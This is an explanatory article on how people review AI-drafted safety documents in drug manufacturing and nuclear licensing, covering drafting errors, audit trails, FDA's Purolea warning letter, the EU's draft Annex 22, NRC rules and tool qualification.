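# Human review of AI-generated safety documents in regulated operations: audit trails, traceability and error detection

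## AI-drafted safety documents and the errors they contain

In human review of AI-generated safety documents, a qualified person examines an AI-drafted text and accepts, corrects or rejects it before anyone uses it to run a plant, make a drug or license a product. A safety document here is any document that a regulator or operator relies on to show that a plant, product or procedure is safe or complies with the rules. The detection rate is the share of the draft's errors that the reviewer finds, and an escaped error is one that remains in the document after review.

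Review by a second person is much older than AI, but AI has changed the drafting. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, can write in a day what takes a team weeks, and the result reads fluently even when it is wrong. Six kinds of document come up most often.

- A hazard analysis lists what can go wrong, how bad it would be and what controls it. Engineers usually write it in workshops, colleagues check it, and a safety manager signs.
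- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer or operator writes it, an independent assessor usually checks it, and a manager who answers for the system signs.
- A documented safety analysis describes a US Department of Energy nuclear facility, its safety systems and the accidents it must withstand. Nuclear safety analysts and design engineers write it and the department approves it, as Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, describe.
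- A manufacturing procedure tells workers how to make a product, and a batch record shows what they did for one batch. In US drug plants one person prepares and signs the master record, a second checks and signs it, and the quality unit reviews each completed batch record before release.
- A drug-safety narrative tells what happened to one patient who fell ill while taking a medicine. Drug-safety staff or medical writers draft it, a physician usually checks the medical judgement, and the company answers for it to the regulator.
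- A regulatory submission is the file with which a company asks for a licence or approval. Specialists from many departments write it, a regulatory affairs group checks it, and an authorised officer signs. It can be enormous: Sinha Roy and colleagues put the US regulator's review of one small-reactor design, NuScale's, at about two million pages and over 250,000 staff hours.

AI is used to draft some of these documents, but its use is uneven. The best-known case in drug manufacturing is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, according to the passage reproduced in *Won’t Get Fooled Again*, a commentary by the law firm AGG. NutraIngredients' *FDA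 warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

In a trial that the Department of Energy announced in spring 2026, AI drafted a 208-page chapter of a nuclear licence application in about a day, compared with the usual four to six weeks for a team (Nuclear News, *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026). Operating plants have adopted AI more widely, but mostly for tasks other than drafting. By October 2026, nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). That figure reflects search more than drafting, because the first tools in NIVA, the assistant offered to the whole fleet, are a "knowledge assistant" and an "operating experience assistant"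 (Axios, *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). In May, Carpenter-Graffy and Maheras (2026) were still assessing whether AI could feasibly draft safety reports on transporting very small reactors, in *Draft Feasibility Assessment for Use of AI in Preparing Transportation Safety Analysis*. These examples do not establish how common AI drafting is.

### How retrieval-augmented drafting works

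The simplest way to get a draft is to describe the system to a language model and ask for the document. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that 38 relied mainly on this kind of prompting and 15 mainly on retrieval. The problem with prompting alone is that most facts about a particular plant or device are private, so the model's training is unlikely to have covered them. Retrieval-augmented drafting tries to fix this by first fetching passages from a document library for the language model to write from.

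Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear describe one such system in *From Data to Evidence*, with enough detail to trace an error to the step that introduced it. They built the system at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, to draft the safety analysis report for a very small reactor at Idaho State University.

The team first gathers design documents, calculations, earlier reports and regulatory guidance (about 140 documents here, some of them scans), and software extracts the contents. If the extraction drops tables and drawings, the values in them never reach the draft. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in another trial at the laboratory. Old versions of documents can also introduce errors. Two chapters of the university reactor's draft disagreed on its rated power because one source gave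 a limit from before an amendment, even though the system labels older versions as superseded and searches the current ones first.

Next the software splits each document into passages and records the document, page and section each came from. Some systems cut at a fixed length; Mandelli and colleagues cut at headings, so that a paragraph on coolant flow stays whole. A bad cut can separate a number from its condition, such as a flow rate from the words "with both pumps running", and the draft then gives the number as if it always held. Sinha Roy and colleagues redrafted one section with different passage lengths, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). At 300 tokens the draft covered the reactor building in detail and everything else thinly. At 2,400 it repeated the reactor-building part almost word for word. They used an older model, gpt-4o, and compared the outputs by eye, so their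 results don't justify copying the exact lengths.

For each section of the draft, the system then looks for passages that match. An embedding model turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A keyword index finds exact terms, such as the number of a regulation. Mandelli and colleagues merge the two rankings by giving each passage the score

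1.0 / (61 + its place in the ranking by meaning) + 1.5 / (61 + its place in the keyword ranking)

and sending the highest scorers forward. A passage in place 2 by keyword and place 20 by meaning gets 0.0362; with the places reversed it gets 0.0344. Exact wording wins a close contest. That is what one wants for regulation numbers, but it can also favour general guidance that happens to use the section's own title.

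Text about other designs enters drafts mainly through passage matching. One section of the university reactor's draft gave the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched fuel, because the search had retrieved guidance written for other reactor types. A stricter relevance cutoff, the minimum score a passage needs, keeps out some of this text but can also remove useful details. When Sinha Roy and colleagues set the cutoff at 20%, the draft included plausible nuclear features with no clear basis in the project's documents. At 100%, it lost the explicit wind and snow loads.

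The prompt contains the chosen passages and instructions on which topics the section must cover, what format to use, and which systems this plant does not have. People write those instructions, and gaps in them cause errors in the text. The model wrote about systems the plant lacks when Mandelli and colleagues had not yet declared them absent. The passages for one section also nearly filled the model's input window, and the run aborted. The team got the run to finish by cutting the passages from 16 to 4, which makes omissions more likely.

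When the model generates the text, it can get a figure wrong, add a claim from its training that no source passage supports, or drop a condition that the prompt contained. Many systems draft each section from its own set of passages, so two sections can contradict each other. Some also pass the work between several model instances. In the trial by Sinha Roy and colleagues, a limit on the number of turns cut these exchanges short, and fragments of the exchanges ended up in the document.

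Mandelli and colleagues instruct the model to cite a passage for every factual claim and to insert a marker where evidence is lacking. In the final stage, software compares each sentence with the retrieved passages and flags it if the best similarity score is below 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. A second model can judge the flagged sentences, and a scanner lists quantities whose values differ between sections.

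These checks can miss errors. "The valve opens at 510 kPa" is so close to "The valve opens at 150 kPa" that a similarity score will rarely separate them, and the second model checks only what the score has flagged. The sentence about highly enriched fuel came from a retrieved passage, so it could match its source very well. The scanner compares values as text, so it would flag 500 psi against 3.45 MPa, which are equal, and pass a wrong figure that recurs in every section. Mandelli and colleagues aim to make doubtful passages visible to reviewers and do not claim that their checks prevent unsupported text.

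### Kinds of error

The examples below come from one invented document, a safety analysis for a small reactor with a single relief valve that opens at 150 kPa.

| Error | Invented example | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The draft gives the opening pressure as 510 kPa. | Generation, or an outdated document in the library |
| True of another design but not this one | "Emergency core cooling starts automatically." This reactor has no such system. | Matching, or a prompt that fails to rule the system out |
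| Unsupported statement | "Operators test the valve every month." No document in the library gives a test interval. | Generation |
| Omission | The plant's hazard list includes a blocked vent line. The draft never mentions it. | Any step |
| Confused technical category | The draft classes the valve as "safety significant". The design record has "safety class", the stricter category. | Generation |
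| Contradiction between sections | Section 2 describes one relief valve, section 6 two. | Mixed versions in the library, or section-by-section generation |
| Leftover drafting text | "[Insert valve model]", or "I will now expand this section." | Generation and final assembly |

An unsupported statement may be true. The operators may well test the valve every month, but the statement is still a fault because nobody can confirm it from the available sources. It is worse when a sentence about emergency core cooling accurately reports a real document but is false for this plant, because a reviewer who checks only the citation will approve it.

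An omission leaves no text to question, so a reviewer can find it only by drawing on something outside the document, such as the list of required topics, the hazard log or experience of similar plants. In the prompting studies that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed, recurring problems included missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak countermeasures. Generic or duplicate entries make a list look thorough even when a rare hazard is missing.

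Assigning the wrong category can look like a small error but have far-reaching effects. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved can avert harm). A fixed table converts the three ratings into an integrity level, from QM, where ordinary quality management is enough, through A to D. Severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 2 give level C. If the controllability rating is 1 instead, the level drops to B, and the safety requirements that depend on it become less strict.

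*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that drives off or accelerates when it should not. Given a few worked examples, every model named the people at risk almost exactly as the engineers had, scoring above 0.95 out of 1. The best score for the causal chain behind the hazardous event was 0.200. Another language model did this scoring, and its marks closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample. For the integrity level, the best macro-F1 score was 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts rare levels as heavily as common ones.

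The direction of the mistakes matters more to a reviewer than the average. Of the cases that the engineers had placed at level A, B or C, the models put 14.9% in QM, which would remove all the special safety requirements. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. Engineers also differ, though far less. The two who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

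### Auditability, traceability, provenance and review

People often use four terms for handling AI-drafted safety documents as if one implied the others. Human-in-the-loop review means a qualified person examines the AI's draft and must accept, correct or reject it before use. Traceability means a reader can follow each statement back to its source and forward to whatever depends on it. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a piece of text or data. Auditability means an outsider can later establish from the records how the document was produced, who checked it and what they decided.

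Take the sentence "The relief valve opens at 150 kPa" and suppose that four companies have it in their files.

The first company has only traceability. A link ties the sentence to the valve calculation, and an index lists the alarm setting and the test procedure that depend on it. But no qualified person has read the sentence, and nobody recorded who or what wrote it, so an inspector could not reconstruct how it got there.

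In the second case, the file history shows that a certain model wrote the sentence on 3 March and that a typist changed 105 to 150 the same afternoon. This records the text's provenance, but it doesn't link either number to a calculation. No engineer looked at the numbers, and an inspector would find no check or decision in the history.

An engineer at the third company compared the draft with the calculation, corrected the figure and told a colleague the page could go out. This was human-in-the-loop review, possibly a good one. The company saved only the clean final text, so a year later nobody can show that the review took place or what it changed.

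The fourth case is a document that is auditable but has no sources to trace and no qualified review. The log shows that two models wrote three drafts without source documents, that a clerk merged them, and that the site manager, who is not an engineer, released the result without reading it. An inspector can therefore establish what happened, including that nobody checked the document. The log records the origin of the document as a whole, which auditability requires, but not which draft supplied the sentence about the valve.

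A fifth company could have all four and still be wrong about the valve. If the linked calculation contains the mistake, a reviewer who only compares the two numbers will find that they agree.

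## What regulators require of the record and the person who signs

Most of the rules on who must check and sign a safety document are decades older than language models, and they apply no matter how a company produced the text. US medicines law is the most detailed about electronic records. US nuclear law goes furthest in separating the checker from the author. The EU AI Act deals with AI directly, but most drafting tools fall outside its strictest part.

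### US medicines

Every US drug maker must have a quality control unit (quality unit), the people with authority to approve or reject materials, finished drugs and paperwork. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the regulations on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the quality unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, makes no exception for text that software wrote.

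Under section 211.100 (eCFR, 1978), the departments concerned draft, review and approve each production procedure and any later change to it, and the quality unit then reviews and approves it. Section 211.186 (eCFR, 1978) requires two signatures on the master production record, which is the template for making every batch of a drug. Even if a model wrote every line of that record, one person must sign as the preparer and another must check it.

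If the quality unit finds an unexplained discrepancy in a batch record, the company must investigate it and any other batches it may have affected. This matters for AI drafts because one wrong weight in a master record goes into every batch made from it. Companies must keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, or for three years after distribution for certain over-the-counter drugs with no expiry date.

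Part 11 of the same title sets conditions for keeping these records and signatures on a computer. Its central requirement is an audit trail, an automatic, time-stamped log of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Under eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), a change must not hide what was there before, and the company must keep the log as long as the record. An electronic signature must belong to only one person. The signed record must show that person's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. The company must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can easily move it to another record.

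Suppose a model drafts a mixing time of 20 minutes, a process engineer changes it to 30, and a quality manager approves the page at 16:02. If all of this happens in a system that Part 11 covers, an inspector can later see both figures, when the engineer made the change and who approved it. The inspector can't see why 30 is right, because Part 11 doesn't require a reason for a change. The inspector also can't tell whether the manager opened the validation report or scrolled to the bottom of the page.

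The first part of that history is often in a system that Part 11 doesn't cover. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), a single-author article by the head of a vendor, says that Part 11 applies to electronic records that other regulations require or that a firm relies on for regulated work. A chat in which someone tried out wording is probably neither. Part 11 may apply, however, if the firm stores source documents or reviewers' comments there and would use them to defend the final text. The article advises firms to decide this in advance and write the decision down, which is sensible because a firm could otherwise discover during an inspection that its only evidence of review was in a deleted chat. In earlier guidance on Part 11's scope, FDA acknowledged complaints that broad readings of the audit-trail and validation rules would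 raise costs and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health.

### The Purolea warning letter

FDA applied section 211.22(c) to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records. Inspectors visited the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. The company told them it used the agents to help it comply with FDA's requirements, according to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026).

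FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with CGMP. FDA didn't quote any errors from them, and the missing review would have been a violation even if the text had been good. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the company released its drugs, or that the plant had adequate production controls.

Commentators most often quote the exchange about process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a drug that meets its specification. Purolea had shipped drugs without validating the process. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its AI agent, in FDA's retelling, "never told you it was required". FDA recorded this as overreliance on AI. The failure was also an omission, so a reviewer could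 have caught it only by already knowing the regulations or by comparing the documents with them.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote. If it starts again and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". That is broader than documents. It would cover an agent's advice that a step is unnecessary, which is close to what went wrong with process validation. FDA also told the company to:

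- reply within 15 working days, with evidence of any corrections
- explain how it would verify drugs already on the market and still within their expiry dates
- notify FDA before resuming production

In the warning letter, FDA recommended a qualified consultant and an audit of the whole operation, and warned that it could seek seizure of products or an injunction. FDA relied on existing regulations, so the letter created no new rule, and a warning letter is not a court ruling.

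*What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech* (Nichols, 2026) argues that AI had very little to do with the violations. In Nichols's account, the company had no working quality unit and tried to fill the gap with AI, so there would have been nobody to hand even perfect drafts to. Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software and stands to gain from the advice to get a proper quality system first. But the rest of FDA's findings support the argument. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened directly from manufacturing to the outdoors. The company released drugs without testing them for microbes, relied on suppliers' certificates that it hadn't verified, and didn't adequately test the identity of ingredients at high risk of contamination. It also sold unapproved products labelled for shingles and genital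 herpes. The company would have broken the same rule if it had approved a human consultant's procedures without reading them.

I̶n̶c̶i̶d̶e̶n̶t̶a̶l̶ is still slightly too strong a word for the AI's part.

The company relied on the AI agent for its understanding of the law. The agent also produced what looked like a master production record for people who could not have written one themselves. Kalie Richardson, an attorney interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), saw no sign that FDA objects to AI drafting. In Richardson's view, nobody at the firm knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. The case does not show how thorough a review has to be, because the firm had not done one.

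### EU medicines

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice covers documents in Chapter 4 and computer systems in Annex 11. Under the 2011 version of Chapter 4, authorised people approve, sign and date any document that contains instructions. Whoever alters an entry signs and dates the change and leaves the original readable. Companies keep batch documents for one year after the batch expires or five years after a Qualified Person certifies it, whichever is longer. The Qualified Person is a named expert with legal responsibility for releasing medicines.

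Annex 11, also from 2011, is looser than Part 11 about automatic audit trails, because a company decides from a risk assessment whether a system needs one. It is stricter about changes and deletions of relevant data, for which the company should document the reason. In the mixing-time example, a European inspector could expect to find out why 20 became 30. The company should also review its audit trails regularly.

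In July 2025 European regulators published revised drafts of both texts for comment, along with a new draft Annex 22 on AI. The draft annex covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Language models usually fail the second condition, and under the draft they "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (quoted in Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). Critical applications are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other work, a company may use a language model if qualified and trained staff make sure the output is fit for purpose, according to ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*.

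It isn't obvious which side of that line a drafting tool falls on. Workers follow a master production instruction to make the medicine, so an AI-drafted one looks critical. A company could argue that the draft affects nothing directly, because a person must approve it before anyone follows it. That argument depends on how well the person reviews the draft, so a company that relies on it should be able to show more evidence of the review than a signature.

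Under the draft annex, a company should keep records when a model informs a person's decision. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, a person may also have to review every output. If the company has tested the model less thoroughly, it should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any manual process. Drapeau interprets this to mean that a company has to prove more about the reviewer when it can prove less about the model.

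The exclusion of language models may not last. By February 2026 the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments, and industry groups were asking regulators to allow language models in critical work under a risk-based framework, according to EMA (2026), the European Medicines Agency's notes of a meeting with them. The regulators took no position at the meeting. EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to gather advice on guardrails and other controls, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes the agency as reassessing the exclusion. As of 11 August, Drapeau found no final annex, and EMA's inspectors planned to send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. On 17 November, the trade newsletter Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called it a draft. Until regulators adopt a final version, the exclusion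 indicates their thinking but isn't binding.

### US nuclear power

Under 10 CFR 50.9, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires information that an applicant or licensee gives it to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same applies to information that the rules require them to keep. The text, in NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), sets a standard for the information and does not mention reviewers, signatures or audit trails. If an application gives the relief valve's opening pressure as 510 kPa instead of 150, the applicant is answerable under this rule whether a person or an AI system wrote the figure. Leaving out the blocked vent line can also be a violation, because the information must be complete.

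Licensees must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires the report. They violate this requirement only if they fail to report something they have identified. A licensee that misses a problem through careless review wouldn't break the reporting rule, but its inaccurate document could still break the rule on completeness and accuracy. Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing route for reactors, has its own section on completeness and accuracy (eCFR, *Completeness and accuracy of information*).

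Appendix B to Part 50 covers the checking itself. It sets 18 criteria for quality assurance of work that affects a plant's safety-related functions. CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* is an unofficial copy of the text as amended in March 2026. Four of the criteria matter most for AI drafts.

Criterion I lets an applicant delegate quality-assurance work to contractors, agents or consultants, but the applicant remains responsible for it. Checkers must have enough authority to raise problems and enough independence from cost and schedule. Criterion III requires someone other than the original designer to verify a design, including its accident analyses. The checker may work for the same organisation and may use a design review, an alternative calculation or a test. Criterion VI requires authorised staff to review procedures, drawings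 and similar documents for adequacy before release, and changes normally go back to the organisations that reviewed the original. Criterion XVII requires records of reviews and of the qualifications of the people involved.

Criterion III requires someone other than the designer to verify the work, but its drafters had no reason to consider whether an engineer who prompts a model, edits the result and then checks it meets that requirement. The cautious answer is no, because the engineer chose the inputs and shaped the text, so a second engineer should do the verification. Otherwise a company could meet the independence rule just by having a machine write the first draft.

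The NRC has no rule specifically on AI-drafted applications. Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that an NRC staff working group compared nine ways of giving guidance on AI. The group favoured guidance documents, and new rulemaking and making no change were among its least preferred options. It also observed that without guidance, applicants and evaluators both find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete.

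On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed letting licensees choose a new quality-assurance framework, which it called internationally aligned, as an alternative to Appendix B (NRC, 2026). The new framework would set performance-based criteria and scale the requirements to the equipment concerned (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The final rule is planned for 26 February 2027, according to a September timeline from Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

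### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

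Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A reactor's safety analysis can stay in use for decades, so a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have lost them long before anyone questioned the text.

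A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside conformity assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery or medical devices. It is also high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as being a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A tool that drafts a power station's hazard analysis is normally neither, because it helps engineers write about the safety equipment but isn't part of it. If the operator connected the same model to the plant so that it set alarm limits or shut a valve, it could become a safety component. In medicine, a tool that writes the technical file for an infusion pump isn't high-risk merely because the pump is a regulated device. Software that calculates a patient's dose may itself be a medical device, which would make it high-risk if it needs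 outside assessment. Even a system with an Annex III use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and has only a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human assessment, but the provider has to document that judgement. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

Amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. A company drafting safety documents today therefore works mainly under the older sector rules, and for most drafting tools that will still be true in 2028.

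### Does a required signer only shift the blame?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight can protect institutions better than it protects the public. Green compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight then makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors pass responsibility to front-line staff.

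Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person in this position to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

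A document reviewer has some advantages over a pilot, including access to the sources and usually days rather than seconds to decide. But if a model drafts in one day a chapter that used to take a team six weeks, a manager who gets it on Thursday for a Friday deadline can't repeat six weeks of thinking. Drapeau, who defends human sign-off, concedes that a reviewer sees only the finished text, without a reliable trace of how the model produced it, and that the wrong passages sound as confident as the right ones.

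The usual argument for requiring a named signer is that it gives that person a reason to check. Part 11 requires written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures, with the stated aim of deterring falsification. Drapeau similarly argues that a person and a model can share the work but not the signature. Requiring a signature also gives the reviewer some leverage, since the document can't go out until that person agrees.

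This is a good argument for having a signer, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. Fear of blame can make a capable reviewer read more carefully, but it can't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks, as at Purolea, or time the schedule doesn't allow. The nuclear rule on independence from cost and schedule and the AI Act's rule on competence and support deal with part of the problem. The law also places much of the responsibility on the company, since 10 CFR 50.9 binds the applicant or licensee and FDA held Purolea responsible as a firm. The danger Elish describes may be greater inside the company, when managers look for someone to discipline. Green would go further and require an institution to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the tool. None of the regimes here has such a general requirement for AI-drafted documents.

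### Common requirements and gaps

Draft Annex 22 comes closest to setting a performance standard. Under its section 4.3, a model should do at least as well as the process it replaces, though Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process. Monitoring the operator's performance could produce an error rate for reviewers, but the draft sets no target for it. FDA's draft framework for judging a model's credibility concerns the tool more than the person reading its drafts. So do the standards for tool qualification, which is formal evidence that software's outputs don't need to be checked one by one.

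| | US medicines | EU medicines | US nuclear | EU AI Act, high-risk systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named reviewer | Two people sign each master record; the quality unit approves procedures | An authorised person signs and dates instructions | Authorised staff approve; someone other than the designer verifies a design | The deployer assigns competent people, who need not sign each output |
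| Review before use | Yes | Yes | Yes, for documents under Appendix B | People must be able to override the output; no general duty to review every one |
| Retained record | Batch records, usually for one year after expiry | Batch records, for one year after expiry or five after certification, whichever is longer | Records of reviews and qualifications; the period varies | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
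| Change history | Time-stamped audit trail | Signed changes with the original readable; audit trail according to risk | Changes go back for review and approval | Event logs, which need not show edits to a text |
| Required detection rate for reviewers | None | None | None | None |
| Minimum review time per page | None | None | None | None |

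## Deciding how much review a document needs

No regulator sets a detection rate or a minimum time per page, so each company has to decide how closely to check a draft. Safety engineers have long faced a similar decision about compilers, code generators and other software they use to build safety-related systems. They can either check each output or qualify the tool so that nobody has to.

### Qualifying the tool or checking its output

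Under ISO 26262, the car-industry standard, a company gives each tool two ratings, which Siemens, a seller of chip-design software, explains on its blog. Tool impact is TI1 if there is an argument that the tool cannot introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if confidence is high that something will prevent or catch a malfunction, TD2 if it is medium and TD3 if it is lower. Together the ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL).

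| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, says in *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* that tools at TCL2 or TCL3 need formal qualification but tools at TCL1 do not.

A tool that drafts hazard analyses is TI2 because it can assign a hazardous event the wrong integrity level. Its confidence level therefore depends on the review. If an engineer rates every event from scratch and then compares the results with the draft, the company can argue for TD1 and skip qualification. If the engineer only reads down the list and signs, TD3 is the more accurate rating, and the same software needs the most demanding qualification. Because TD1 relies on reviewers catching the tool's errors, a company should know their detection rate before claiming it.

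Aviation has a similar rule in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. A developer must qualify any tool that replaces or reduces a required step, unless someone verifies the tool's output. The companion standard, DO-330, sets five qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A code generator for software whose failure could be catastrophic needs TQL-1. A tool that only tests software, which could miss an error but not introduce one, needs TQL-4 or TQL-5.

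IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into three classes. According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, the class depends on how a tool can introduce errors or fail to detect them. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can end up in the running software. T2 tools test or verify the software, and T3 tools produce output that contributes to it directly or indirectly. An AI drafting tool fits T3 better than T1 if programmers work from its drafts, even though it produces only prose. If a draft drops "within 2 seconds" from a safety requirement, for example, the code may have no time limit either.

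The abstract of *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) noted that safety standards had no common approach to tools. They do share the principle that the more thoroughly people verify a tool's output, the less a company has to prove about the tool.

Companies that use language models will usually end up verifying the output, because the models are hard to qualify. Qualifying a tool starts with stating what it must do. For a compiler, the definition of the programming language largely determines which output is correct, but no such definition exists for a complete hazard analysis. A language model can also write different text from the same prompt, the vendor can replace it with a new version, and good results on one plant's documents are weak evidence about the next plant's. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*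 (2025) lists related problems with AI models in general. Their training data vary in quality, it can be hard to understand how they reach a result or to quantify their accuracy, and their performance can change when new inputs differ from the training data.

Some parts of a drafting system are easier to qualify than others. For example, a script that copies the relief valve's opening pressure from the design database into the draft has one correct result, so engineers can test it thoroughly. The language model never writes the number because the script inserts it, but someone still has to check the sentence around it.

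### FDA's credibility framework

FDA's draft framework for AI in drug decisions starts from the job that the model does. FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance in a particular context of use, with evidence to support it. A company works through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
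3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong, based on how severe and how probable that harm is. The company rates the consequence without regard to how it uses the model.

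FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In a trial of Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction, a model's output alone determines which participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. Drug B is an injection, and a model uses images to check whether each vial holds the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the risk medium.

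The Drug B example is useful for thinking about document review, though FDA does not apply it that way. The model's influence falls because staff measure real vials, which gives them evidence independent of the model. An engineer who recalculates the relief valve's opening pressure also adds independent evidence, but one who reads "150 kPa" and finds it plausible adds very little, and the model is still almost the only source of the figure. FDA says that if a use involves a human in the loop, the company should evaluate the person and the model as a team.

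Many drafting tools fall outside the framework. It excludes AI that a company uses for "operational efficiencies", which FDA says include drafting a regulatory submission, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This exclusion clearly covers a tool that formats chapters, but a company would have trouble arguing that it covers a tool that chooses which side effects a summary mentions, because that choice could affect what FDA learns about safety. FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

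The January 2025 text is still the version to use, but it remained a draft in 2026, more than a year after the comment period closed (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists ten broad principles that the agency developed with its European counterpart and issued in January 2026. In July, FDA's drug centre added to its list of planned guidance a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

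FDA is considering a similar pair of ratings for medical devices that use generative AI. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the two factors in FDA's August discussion paper as how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Searching for "super intelligence" as well as "AI" may help find later versions, because FDA (2026) is switching to that term under an executive order.

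### When checking pays

A manager cannot tell from a rating such as TCL3 or "high risk" how long to spend reviewing a draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a method for calculating that time by expressing every cost in minutes. The mathematics comes from the US Navy's search theory of the 1940s.

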